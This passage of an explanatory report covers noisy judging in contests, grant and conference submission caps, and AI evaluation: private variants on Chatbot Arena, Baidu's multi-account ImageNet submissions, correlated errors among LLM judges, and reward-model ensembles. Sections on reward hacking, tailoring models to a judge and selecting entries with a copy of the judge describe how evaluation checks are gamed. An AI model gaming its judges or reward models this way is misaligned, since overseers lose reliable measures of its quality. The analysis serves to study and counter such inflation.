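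Scores fell by almost the same amount, 4.68 points per extra contestant, when measured before contestants could challenge each other's code. In these challenges, contestants could earn points by finding a test that broke a rival's program, so more rivals meant more people looking for bugs in each one. Because scores had already fallen before the challenges, this extra scrutiny does not explain the lower averages. The results were also similar in contests without cash prizes, where contestants competed mainly for ratings and status.

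This is good evidence that both effects exist and are similar in size. It is weaker evidence on whether two contestants are better than two hundred, because 99% of the rooms held between 15 and 20 people. We can also learn little from it about noisy judging, because the programs were scored by automated suites with hundreds of test cases, so the top-scoring program was probably one of the best.

### Why noise attracts weaker applicants

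A central question in Adda and Ottaviani's *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* is how noise affects who enters. In their model, candidates for research grants know the merit of their own projects, but reviewers see it with error. Applying costs c and a grant is worth v, so a candidate applies if the chance of winning is at least c/v.

Noise makes winning depend less on merit. Strong applicants win less often, which leaves more grants for weaker ones, so candidates who would have stayed away now find it worth applying. The next table shows this effect when merit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, there are grants for 10% of all candidates, and an application costs a fifth of a grant's value.

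| Standard deviation of noise | Candidates who apply | Applicants who win | Winners' average merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 55% | 1.65 |
| 1 | 25% | 41% | 1.49 |
| 2 | 32% | 31% | 1.27 |

With perfect judging, only the candidates who will win apply. Noise of 1 more than doubles the number of applications without adding any good projects to the population. A rise in applications can therefore be a sign of unreliable judging, though an organiser may take it as a sign of a healthy contest.

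If the number of grants rises and falls with the number of applications, some noise is necessary to keep people applying. Suppose a funder always accepts the top 30% of applicants, and everyone knows exactly where they rank. The bottom 70% will not apply. The funder will then accept only 30% of those who remain, so the bottom 70% of that group will drop out too, and eventually nobody will apply. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation.

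Their evidence comes from the European Research Council (ERC), a large public funder. Until 2014 each of its three broad domains had a fixed budget, and panels competed for funds only within their own domain. A reform then divided the whole budget among all panels in proportion to the applications they received. If the theory is right, panels noisier than their new competitors should have gained.

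The ERC's individual review scores were not available, so the researchers measured disagreement among reviewers at the Research Council of Norway, using 40,156 grades. A text classifier matched the Norwegian applications to the 25 ERC panels. Reviewers agreed most in mathematics and astronomy and least in history and cultural studies. A panel with noise one standard deviation higher received 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations more applications, depending on the measure of agreement. Its share of the budget rose by about half a percentage point, from a typical 4%.

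These estimates assume that Norwegian and ERC reviewers disagree to a similar extent in each field. The funding rule also increases the effect of noise, because a panel that attracts more applications gets more money, which attracts still more applications. The effect should be smaller in a contest with a fixed prize. The rule gives a field a reason to make its own judging less reliable, and in an extension of the model some fields do so.

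### Trying again after a rejection

Noise also helps weak contestants who can submit the same work again. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies authors who know how good their paper is and can resubmit it to a leading conference until it gets in. Acceptance there is worth V, while acceptance at a less selective outlet is guaranteed and worth 1. Each round of waiting multiplies the value of a later acceptance by η, a factor below 1, so a higher η means more patience.

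If the conference accepts a paper with probability P in each round, the value of continuing to submit it is

PV / (1 − η(1 − P))

The author keeps trying if this is more than 1, which means that P must be above

(1 − η) / (V − η)

With V = 2 and η = 0.9, the required chance is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. Every paper with a better chance than this will eventually get in. With V = 5, the required chance is only 2.4%.

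The resubmission gap is the difference between the conference's official threshold and the quality of the weakest paper that authors find worth submitting. For one review with normally distributed noise, it is the number of standard deviations of noise that a review exceeds with probability (1 − η)/(V − η):

| Value of acceptance, V | η = 0.9 | η = 0.95 | η = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 3.09 |
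| 5 | 1.97 | 2.25 | 3.48 |

A conference with V = 5 and η = 0.9 that wants only papers of quality 0 or better must therefore require a review score of at least 1.97 standard deviations of noise. The policy works because researchers with worse papers stop submitting them, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time, since a paper of quality 0 needs 41 submissions on average before the conference accepts it.

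These numbers overstate what real authors would do, since few would submit one paper 41 times. Real authors are also unsure how good their papers are and learn from reviews. When Zhang and colleagues simulated such authors, they found a considerably worse trade-off between conference quality and the number of reviews, because the authors sorted themselves less accurately.

Patience matters most in the last column, where waiting carries almost no penalty. As η approaches 1, the gap grows without limit, and no fixed threshold can keep bad papers out.

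### Why weak contestants take risks

A contestant who is unlikely to win with ordinary work has little to lose by gambling. Fang and Noe (2018) study this gambling in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, where each contestant has a fixed average performance but can choose how widely it varies.

Suppose half the contestants are strong, with an average performance of 3, and half are weak, with an average of 1. No performance can be below zero. If winning takes a score of 2, a strong contestant can win by always scoring 3. A weak contestant who always scores 1 never wins, but one who scores 0 or 2 with equal probability wins half the time with the same average.

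If a larger field raises the winning score to 12, strong contestants must gamble as well. They can reach 12 a quarter of the time, and weak ones a twelfth of the time, so 75% of those who reach it are strong. If the winning score rises to 120, everyone's chance falls by a factor of ten, but the proportion stays at 75%. Without gambling, a large field would almost certainly include a strong contestant, who would beat all the weak ones. Gambling therefore limits how much an organiser gains by admitting more people. Fang and Noe find that once competition is fierce enough, a larger pool increases risk-taking without improving the expected quality of the winner. If the newcomers are weaker on average, a smaller pool can give a better winner.

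An organiser's view of such gambles should depend on whether they vary the quality of the work or the judge's errors. A risky design may turn out to be excellent, and the organiser needs only one success, so a large field helps on an uncertain problem. A contestant can also gamble on the judge by submitting work that is hard to assess. This widens the judge's errors without making an excellent entry more likely. The calculation for auction bidders with unequal precision showed how strongly such errors can favour the noisiest bidders. A heavy upper tail in the scores therefore justifies a large field only if it reflects true quality. If it comes from the judge's errors, the extra entries mostly add chances of a large mistake.

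### What carries over to AI selection

The search contest model assumes that the best entry wins, and TopCoder's tests came close to ensuring it. The contest models with noisy reviewers rely instead on contestants who know their own quality and stay out when it is low, a kind of self-selection that a language model's samples lack.

Private knowledge of this kind can make up for a poor judge. In the search contest with drafts at $10, ten contestants each submit one draft from the top 0.1%. If quality is normally distributed, a random choice among these ten is about 3.4 standard deviations better than the average draft and the best is about 3.9 better, so a final judge who chooses at random loses only about half a standard deviation on average. A best-of-N system with the same 10,000 drafts has no contestants to screen them, so it depends entirely on its judge. If the judge's reliability is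 0.5, the chosen draft is only 2.7 standard deviations better than average, and its score overstates its quality by another 2.7. This comparison somewhat overstates the contest's advantage, because contestants who knew that the final choice was random would not bother to make a thousand drafts each.

The same distinction applies to laboratories on a leaderboard. A laboratory screens usefully if it tests its variants on good private tasks and enters only the best one, but it adds to the inflation if it uses the leaderboard's own votes to choose among them. A laboratory that can enter many variants privately also loses little by retrying, so it resembles the most patient authors in the resubmission model. However, that model assumes that authors resubmit the same paper unchanged, whereas a new variant may really be better.

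Best-of-N sampling has no incentive effect, so adding samples doesn't lower the average score as adding contestants did on TopCoder. Extra attempts still help, but perhaps less than in a contest, because samples from one model may be much more alike than programs by twenty people. After one difficult TopCoder problem, a contestant wrote that "almost everybody solved it differently".

The person who pays for the samples does respond to costs. Without rivals, the best stopping point depends on the distribution of quality, unlike in the search contest. Ozdenoren and Erkurt give two cases for a lone searcher who pays c per draw and gains the value of the accepted draw. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the searcher should accept a draw from the top fraction √(2c) of the distribution. If values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the fraction is c. At a cost of 0.0002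 per draw, the searcher takes 50 draws on average in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

Judge noise lowers the best number because it makes each further sample less valuable. In the normal model, the expected quality of a sample, given its score, has a standard deviation of s√R, where s is the standard deviation of true quality and R is reliability. The owner should keep sampling until the expected quality of the best sample so far is z × s√R above the mean, where z satisfies

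φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)) = c / (s√R)

The left side is the average improvement from one more sample, in units of s√R. If a sample costs a thousandth of s, an owner should draw about 300 samples on average with a perfect judge and about 150 with a judge whose reliability is 0.2. An owner who treats the scores as true quality will instead sample more as the judge gets noisier, because noise spreads the scores out and makes another sample look worth paying for.

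## Limiting entries with caps, fees and disclosure rules

When entries take little effort to make and each has a chance of winning because the judge is noisy, contestants have good reason to send in many. An organiser can cap the entries per contestant, cap the total judged, charge a fee, screen entries before judging, or bar contestants for a while after a failure. Journals and funders adopted several such limits in 2025 and 2026, mainly to protect reviewers' time. Benchmark organisers limit submissions to stop contestants from winning by luck.

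### Caps, lotteries and fees

In the earlier example of one good entry against 100 mediocre ones from a single rival, the good entry wins 8% of the time. A cap of one entry per contestant raises its chance to 76%.

A cap on the number of entries judged limits the judge's workload, but it does not help the good entry if the organiser draws entries by lot, because the rival still has nearly all of them. If the judge reads 10 of the 101 entries, the good one has a 10% chance of being among them and then wins about a third of the time, so its overall chance of winning falls to about 3%.

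A fee per entry works even if the organiser doesn't know who is behind each one, because opening more accounts doesn't reduce the total fee. In the same example, going from 4 mediocre entries to 10 raises the rival's chance of winning from 51% to 68%, and going from 10 to 100 raises it to 92%. With a fee of 1% of the prize, going to 10 entries is worthwhile because it costs 6% of the prize and adds 17% in expected winnings, but going on to 100 costs another 90% and adds only 24%. But as *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* points out, fees tend to fail when prizes are high, and they can shut out good contestants with small budgets.

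Fees also change how contestants work. Whitmeyer (2021), in *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests*, studies contestants who choose how much risk to take, see their own result in private and then decide whether to pay to submit it. Suppose there are two contestants, and each has an average performance of 1 whatever risks it takes. Without a fee, each contestant's performance is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the better one averages 1.33. With a fee that is a share c of the prize, each ends up with 0, and submits nothing, with probability c. Otherwise its performance is spread evenly between 0 and 2/(1 − c), and the better of the two averages

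2(2 + c) / 3

In this model, a fee of 20% of the prize raises the best performance from 1.33 to 1.47. The fee makes mediocre results less worth submitting, so contestants gamble more. This benefits the organiser because only the best result matters. If work tends to lose value the longer it continues, some fee still helps, but the highest fee may not be best. The judge in the model sees performance exactly, whereas with a noisy judge, some contestants might gamble on work that is hard to assess.

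An organiser can also add the entry fees to the winner's prize. Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, show that a small fee used this way can produce a better top entry than free entry does. Suppose two people can enter a contest with a prize of $1,000. Taking part costs $200 of effort, and each further dollar of effort adds one point of quality. With free entry, each person enters 80% of the time and the best entry averages 469 points, counting a contest without entries as zero. If entrants also pay $200 each into the prize, each person enters only 67% of the time, but the best entry averages 484 points because the larger prize makes entrants work harder. The gain is small, and the risk that nobody enters rises from 4% to 11%. Ghosh and McAfee assume that the organiser judges quality without error.

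### Screening before judging

Organisers can screen who may compete or which finished entries get a full reading. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the first kind of screening. The organiser ranks registrants by ability, admits the best few and announces the ability of the strongest person left out. Finalists then know that every rival is more able than that person, and decide how hard to work. If the effort required rises in proportion to performance, a shortlist of two gives the highest top performance, 4/3 of the top performance without a shortlist. The size of the shortlist does not affect the finalists' combined performance.

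This result depends on the announcement. In the model in *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022), finalists know only that they are among the top few, and every contestant works hardest when the organiser admits everyone. Both models assume that the organiser can rank ability accurately, although Liu and colleagues report that their result also held in numerical tests with noisy assessment.

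Organizers can screen finished entries with a quick first reading and reserve full review for those with a real chance of success. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates such a system for a machine-learning conference, using a model fitted to the NeurIPS experiments. Of every 1,000 papers, an AI check turns back 200. People who submitted other papers then rank short summaries of the remaining 800, and the top 300 get three full reviews each.

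In the simulation, this system takes 3.4 expert hours per submission, compared with 6 when every paper gets three reviews. It accepts 95.5% of the papers whose true rank is in the top 3–10%, compared with 74%. Nobody has measured how well people judge papers from such summaries, but even if ranking a summary is three times as noisy as a full review, the simulated system still accepts 85.8% of those papers.

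### Exclusion after a failure

A temporary ban makes failure expensive without charging money. In *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests*, researchers have one new idea per round, know how good it is and decide whether to apply for a grant. A grant is worth V, and a rejected application costs C. Applying pays if the chance of success is at least

C / (V + C)

If a rejected applicant must also sit out the next round, and a missed round costs D, the required chance becomes

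(C + D) / (V + C + D)

Suppose a grant is worth 100, a rejected application costs 1 and a missed round costs 10. Applying is then worthwhile if the chance of winning is at least 1% without the ban, or 10% with it. If the grant's value rises to 1,000, the threshold without the ban falls to 0.1%. With the ban it is still about 9%, because the cost of a missed round also rises, to about 100. A ban therefore continues to deter applications with little chance of winning when grants are large, whereas a fixed fee becomes less effective.

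But the ban also weakens competition by excluding some researchers, which encourages weaker applications. The paper proves that the deterrent effect outweighs this one if the prize is large enough. Grants then shift from both ends of the quality range towards the middle. The worst ideas are no longer funded, but neither are some of the best, because the researchers who have them are banned. Very long bans fail completely because they leave so few researchers eligible that nearly all of them can win, so nearly all apply, however weak their ideas.

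The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* is trying a mild cap on submissions. Under the rules in JPART (2026), if editors reject an author's first two manuscripts of a calendar year without sending them to reviewers (a desk rejection), the author can't submit again that year. Other authors may submit three manuscripts a year. Both limits are one higher in 2026, the pilot's first year. The wait to submit again ranges from more than ten months for an author who reaches the limit in February to a few weeks for one who reaches it in December.

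### The submission limits of 2025 and 2026

JPART received 45 to 50 manuscripts a month when its editors took over in autumn 2023, and 119 in April 2026. The editors blame generative AI, which has greatly reduced the work of writing a manuscript but not of evaluating one. Other organisations adopted limits for similar reasons.

The US National Institutes of Health, a large funder of medical research, acted early by announcing a limit for each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project (NIH, 2025). The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) gives the exact wording. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, followed in October 2026, and the *American Journal of Political Science* in November (AJPS, 2026). The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* describes its own system in its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. The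 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has two limits for 2027.

| Organisation | Limit | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Six applications per calendar year, except for training and conference grants | Each principal investigator |
| JPART | Three manuscripts per calendar year, or two if both are desk-rejected | Every author |
| arXiv | Two submissions per calendar month and three active at once | The person who submits |
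| AJPS | Three manuscripts in any 12 months, plus a fourth on request once per calendar year | Every author |
| TMLR | A yearly budget that covers two solo papers or nine papers with nine authors each, doubled for reviewers | Every author |
| ICLR | 20 papers, of which at most one may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors | Every author |

NIH's limit took effect on 25 September 2025 and did not count applications from earlier that year (University of Utah, 2025). NIH said it had seen investigators "submitting large numbers of applications", according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications at 6*.

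Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls arXiv's limit on submissions a "stopgap". arXiv used to leave the limit to each moderator's discretion. In September 2026 it received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record, and notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit.

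All six organisations are mainly protecting the people who read submissions. arXiv's moderators, for example, only check whether a paper meets basic standards and don't pick winners. But a cap also reduces the number of chances one author has to be accepted by luck. In the model that Arbuzov and colleagues use, a paper from the bottom half has a 5% chance of acceptance at a NeurIPS-style conference. An author who submits 20 such papers has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 14% for an author who submits three.

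AJPS argues that its cap will do almost no harm, because its editors know of nobody who has published more than three articles there in 12 months. This doesn't quite follow, because an author who submits six good manuscripts may need all six attempts to get two accepted, and the cap allows only three.

The announcements describe rising workloads but do not measure the limits' effect. JPART plans to review its pilot in June 2027. For now, the best evidence comes from the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, which tests ICLR's rule on new authors and two stricter rules. Under the strictest admission rule, every paper needs an author with a past acceptance. Under the "self-limit of two", each lead author submits only the two papers they think best. The percentages in the second and fourth columns count all papers written, including those the limit kept out.

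| Limit | Papers submitted | Reviewing hours per paper written | Top 3% of papers accepted | Accepted papers from the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | 10.4% |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 96.4% | 5.8 | 89% | 10.7% |
| Past acceptance required | 90.2% | 5.4 | 84% | 11.3% |
| Self-limit of two | 75.6% | 4.5 | 89% | 11.1% |

None of the limits improves the selection. The conference still accepts the same number of papers, so when a limit keeps out a good paper, the same noisy reviewers choose its replacement. A past acceptance is a poor guide to an author's ability because those reviewers also decided it. After three rounds, authors with an acceptance were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the rest. Newcomers led 76% of the papers that ICLR's rule blocked.

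Only the self-limit saved much time, and it kept out about 6% of the top papers. Its results also depend on authors judging their own work more accurately than a reviewer can. ICLR's separate cap of 20 papers affects almost nobody, because fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than that to the previous conference. ICLR says that 20 is not a reasonable number of papers for one person and that it avoided a lower cap to protect junior members of large groups.

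### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case in AI evaluation of developers entering many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al.) analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few large laboratories had privately tested many variants and published only the one they chose. Meta tested the most, with 27 variants before Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

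The researchers also found unequal access to data. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. Such data helps a laboratory tailor a model to the judge. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers asked Arena to stop providers from withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on private variants.

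Arena replied that the researchers had simply assumed the spread between variants that produced the 100 points. It compared the argument to calling the best three-point shooter in American professional basketball lucky, as if all players were equally good. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases, and that new votes keep correcting that score.

A rough calculation shows how much luck is involved. For two evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating difference based on n votes, ignoring ties, is about

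(400 / ln 10) × 2/√n = 347/√n

If each variant gets 3,000 votes, its score has a standard error of 6.3 points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would then score about 10 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 13. With only 300 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 would score about 40 points too high.

A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a spread of about 65 points between them. If every variant had 3,000 votes, noise could account for only about 1% of the variance, so the chosen variant really would please voters more. So Arena is right that the simulated 100 points don't measure luck. But testing more variants still gives the laboratory an advantage, and some of what pleases voters may be style rather than usefulness.

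In late 2026 Arena still has no fixed cap on private variants. Votes cast after a model's release remove most of the luck from its published score, but readers can't tell from them how many variants the laboratory tried.

### Daily limits and the ImageNet case

Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, typically allows each team five submissions a day. This cap slows teams down, but a team that uses its full allowance for 90 days submits 450 times. If all its submissions were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be 3.0 standard errors too high on average, compared with 1.2 for five submissions. Kaggle therefore also makes teams choose a few final submissions, usually two, which it then scores on hidden data.

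The image-recognition test based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a stricter limit. Teams could submit predictions for the hidden test images twice a week. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days. They asked Baidu not to submit again for 12 months.

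Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. The test had 100,000 images, so the standard error of such a result is about 0.066 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good models with independent errors would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is three quarters of Baidu's lead. This effect was probably smaller in practice, because all the submissions were tested on the same images and similar models make similar mistakes. But a team can also use each score to decide what to try next, which can inflate the result more than random retries do.

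### How caps fail

**Contestants can get around caps by splitting or sharing identities.** Baidu used multiple accounts. arXiv's limit applies only to the submitter, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. AJPS counts a paper against every author and forbids multiple profiles, and TMLR threatens lifetime bans for duplicate accounts. But ICLR admits that its rule on new authors gives qualified reviewers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they did not do.

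When a paper counts toward every author's submission limit, a student's only paper can be rejected because a professor on the author list has submitted too many others. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) uses this case to show how unequal the harm can be. The professor still has many other papers, but the student may lose a thesis chapter or a chance at a job.

Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, tries to solve this by charging each author less for a paper with more authors. If the charge falls too fast, though, authors can add names to buy more submissions. Shah uses a standard model of credit in which the first of a authors gets a share 1/H(a), where

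H(a) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a

Counting each paper as 1/H(a) against each author's budget exactly cancels the advantage. A lead author with a budget of 2 can then submit two solo papers or about 5.7 nine-author papers, and the total credit is 2 either way.

TMLR has a more generous limit of nine papers with nine authors each. Since H(9) is about 2.83, someone who leads all nine papers earns 9/2.83, or 3.2, units of credit instead of 2. Padding the author list can therefore be worthwhile, but only if the added authors would not have used their own allowances. Nine active researchers can submit 18 papers between them if they each submit alone, but only nine if they put all nine names on every paper.

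**Contestants can use a copy of the judge to choose their entries privately.** A cap limits only the entries sent to the official judge, so a contestant with the same language model can still score other candidates at home. In the earlier audit example, the scores had a variance of 100, of which 30 came from true quality, 50 from repeating error and 20 from noise. The next table compares three ways to choose one of 100 candidates, with all figures relative to the average candidate.

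| Who chooses from the 100 candidates | Official score | True quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official judge scores all 100 | 25.1 | 7.5 | 17.6 |
| The contestant uses a copy of the judge and submits one | 20.1 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| The contestant uses an equally accurate judge with unrelated errors and submits one | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

A cap of one entry removes less than a third of the score inflation if a contestant can use a copy of the judge to choose which entry to submit. The official judge's random errors will differ from the copy's, but its biases will be the same. A contestant who chooses with an unrelated judge submits an equally good entry but gets a much lower score, so the cap rewards those who copy the judge.

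**A cap can block good entries that come late.** Suppose an author who may submit three papers a year writes six, all drawn from the same range of quality, and submits the first three. Half the time, the best of the six will be one of the three the cap blocks. The loss is larger if the author improves with practice. Allowing an extra manuscript on request, as AJPS does, helps, and so does a rolling period, which frees up places during the year. A fee avoids the problem because a contestant with an excellent late entry can still pay to submit it.

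### When disclosing the number of attempts is enough

If the problem is an exaggerated score, disclosing the number of attempts can substitute for a cap. Readers who know that a rating is the best of 27 variants, each with 3,000 votes, can tell that up to about 13 points of it may be luck. A 10-point lead over a model with one attempt is then weak evidence, while a 40-point lead is strong. A laboratory gains little from retrying if readers discount its score this way, and it can still enter a late improvement.

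Disclosing the number of attempts works only if the count is complete and readers know roughly how noisy each score is. The count should include attempts that the contestant scored with a copy of the judge, but attempts scored with an unrelated test don't matter much because they don't inflate the official score. The platform's operator is the best source for the number of official attempts, since contestants have a reason to leave some out. Arena could print the number of private variants beside each provider's score without revealing what they were.

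Disclosure is not enough when a raw ranking decides the prize, because the lucky entry still wins. It is also not enough when the judge is short of time. It can still reduce the number of entries if entrants find public failure embarrassing. After review, ICLR publishes the authors' names on every paper, including rejected ones, so anyone can count an author's attempts. TMLR also keeps rejected and withdrawn papers public, but their authors may stay anonymous, in which case outsiders can't count their attempts.

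### Fixing N in a team's own pipeline

A developer who selects among its own checkpoints or prompts can turn a cap into a fixed number of candidates, N, chosen before anyone sees the scores. To limit inflation, the team can take the largest N for which

k(N) × e ≤ the inflation it can accept

where e is the standard error of one candidate's score. Suppose the candidates get about 80% of a 500-question test right. The standard error is then 1.8 percentage points, and a team that can accept two points of inflation may compare four candidates. With 2,000 questions, it may compare almost 50. The calculation is cautious, because it treats the candidates as equally good and their errors as independent.

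N has to count every candidate that could have won, including abandoned runs, extra random seeds and prompts tried only once. If five engineers each pick the best of four candidates on the 500-question test and the team releases the best of their five choices, N is 20 and the possible inflation is 3.3 points. This is the same problem as split identities, although nobody intends to cheat. If a loop reuses the same questions, N should include the candidates from every round. A team that keeps adding candidates until a score looks good has not fixed N, unless it follows a stopping rule that it tested beforehand.

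Limiting the number of candidates to control inflation makes sense only when the team will report or rely on the selection score itself. If the team can score the winner again on fresh questions, inflation is no reason to compare fewer candidates. The team can then set N where the measured quality of the chosen candidate stops rising, or where the likely improvement from one more candidate no longer justifies its cost.

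## Using several judges and dividing the judging budget

An organiser can spend a judging budget on more entries, more judgments of each entry, or a closer look at the leading ones. Extra judgments help only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, so the organiser needs to know how similar their errors are before dividing the budget.

### What averaging several judges achieves

Suppose J judges score the same entry. Each judge's error has a standard deviation of e, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

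[J × e² + J(J − 1) × ρe²] / J² = e² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

With independent judges it would be e²/J. The panel is therefore worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no panel with that correlation can be worth more than 1/ρ, or two.

The formula also covers one judge who scores an entry repeatedly, with ρ as the share of the error variance that repeats. In the earlier audit example, the repeating error had a variance of 50 and the noise had a variance of 20, so ρ is 50/70, or 0.71. Any number of repeats is then worth at most 1.4 judgments.

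Averaging can also make a good judge worse. If a second judge's errors are r times as large as the first's, the average of the two beats the first judge alone only if

r < √(3 + ρ²) − ρ

The limit is 1.73 for independent errors and 1.30 for ρ = 0.5.

### Why selection finds the errors that judges share

Each judge's error on an entry has a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the judges' scores shrinks only the specific part. The table applies the normal model to the best-scoring of 100 entries, with s = 1 and e = 2.

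| Judges | Winner's true quality | Inflation from shared error | Inflation from judges' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from the correlated panel | 1.12 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Nine with ρ = 0.5 | 1.40 | 2.79 | 0.31 |
| Nine independent | 2.09 | 0 | 0.93 |

The correlated panel picks a better winner than one judge does, but its winner benefits more from shared error (2.79, against 2.24 for the single judge's winner). Because most of the individual noise is gone, shared error accounts for more of the remaining differences between scores and has more influence on which entry wins.

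*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training. As the number of reward models grows, a language model trained on their average score approaches the best possible model if the reward models' errors cancel out. If the reward models share a bias, it instead approaches the model that scores best under that bias.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores, including any disagreement among them, cannot reveal an error the whole panel shares. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers really were better. An organiser can tell the two cases apart only with outside evidence, such as trusted labels.

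### How similar AI judges' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. Shared errors affect judging because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

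Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 models. After adjustment for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family to be right, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). This bias is more likely to change the winner when candidates come from different models, because it may raise scores about equally when one model writes all the candidates.

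Two studies from 2026 measure whole panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labeled each item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. The first five judges accounted for 90% of that. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong in the same way.

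The panel was no better than its best member. On the main set, its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge. On a second set, the vote was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best judge. Kohli picked the best judge using the same labels, which favours that judge slightly, but the 6.5-point gap on the second set's 1,000 items is too large to be luck.

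*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models. Its judges decided which answer was better in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges and reward models. The ten small judges in the table are five models, each with two sets of instructions.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Average judge's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
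|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small open-weight judges | 0.18 | 3.8 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models (the two rows above) | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| The six frontier models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Judges from three different companies made more similar errors than three Google models did. But the panel worth the fewest independent judges was the most accurate, because its members made so few errors. The number of independent judges a panel is worth shows how much averaging helps, not how good the judges are. Adding five weak judges to the six frontier models raised the majority's accuracy by 1.5 points. Some of that gain may come from having an odd number of judges, because Hossain and colleagues count ties as wrong.

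Errors in the labels can make judges look more alike than they are because, as Afrin and Shihab show, a wrong label appears as the same error in every judge. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, but 3% of the labels are wrong. The judges will appear to be right about 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.33 between their errors. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels and found that the correlation barely changed, but they tested this on the small judges, whose real errors far outnumber the false ones. The 0.56 for the three frontier models could therefore be partly due to bad labels. A second, independent set of labels removes the problem. The organiser calculates each judge's errors against both sets, then uses the covariance between one judge's errors on the first set and another's on the second.

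*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the median verdict of three or four judges. The median did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of its test sets. The study also examined 83 confident errors by Jev, a specialised decision model. The median of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

### What reward-model ensembles achieved

Early research on panels of reward models, called ensembles, had more hopeful results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model to measure true quality. With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, ensembles gave final results up to about 30% better than a single model did, and about 75% better when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong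 labels, choosing by the average score eventually made the winner worse as candidates were added, but choosing by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, did not.

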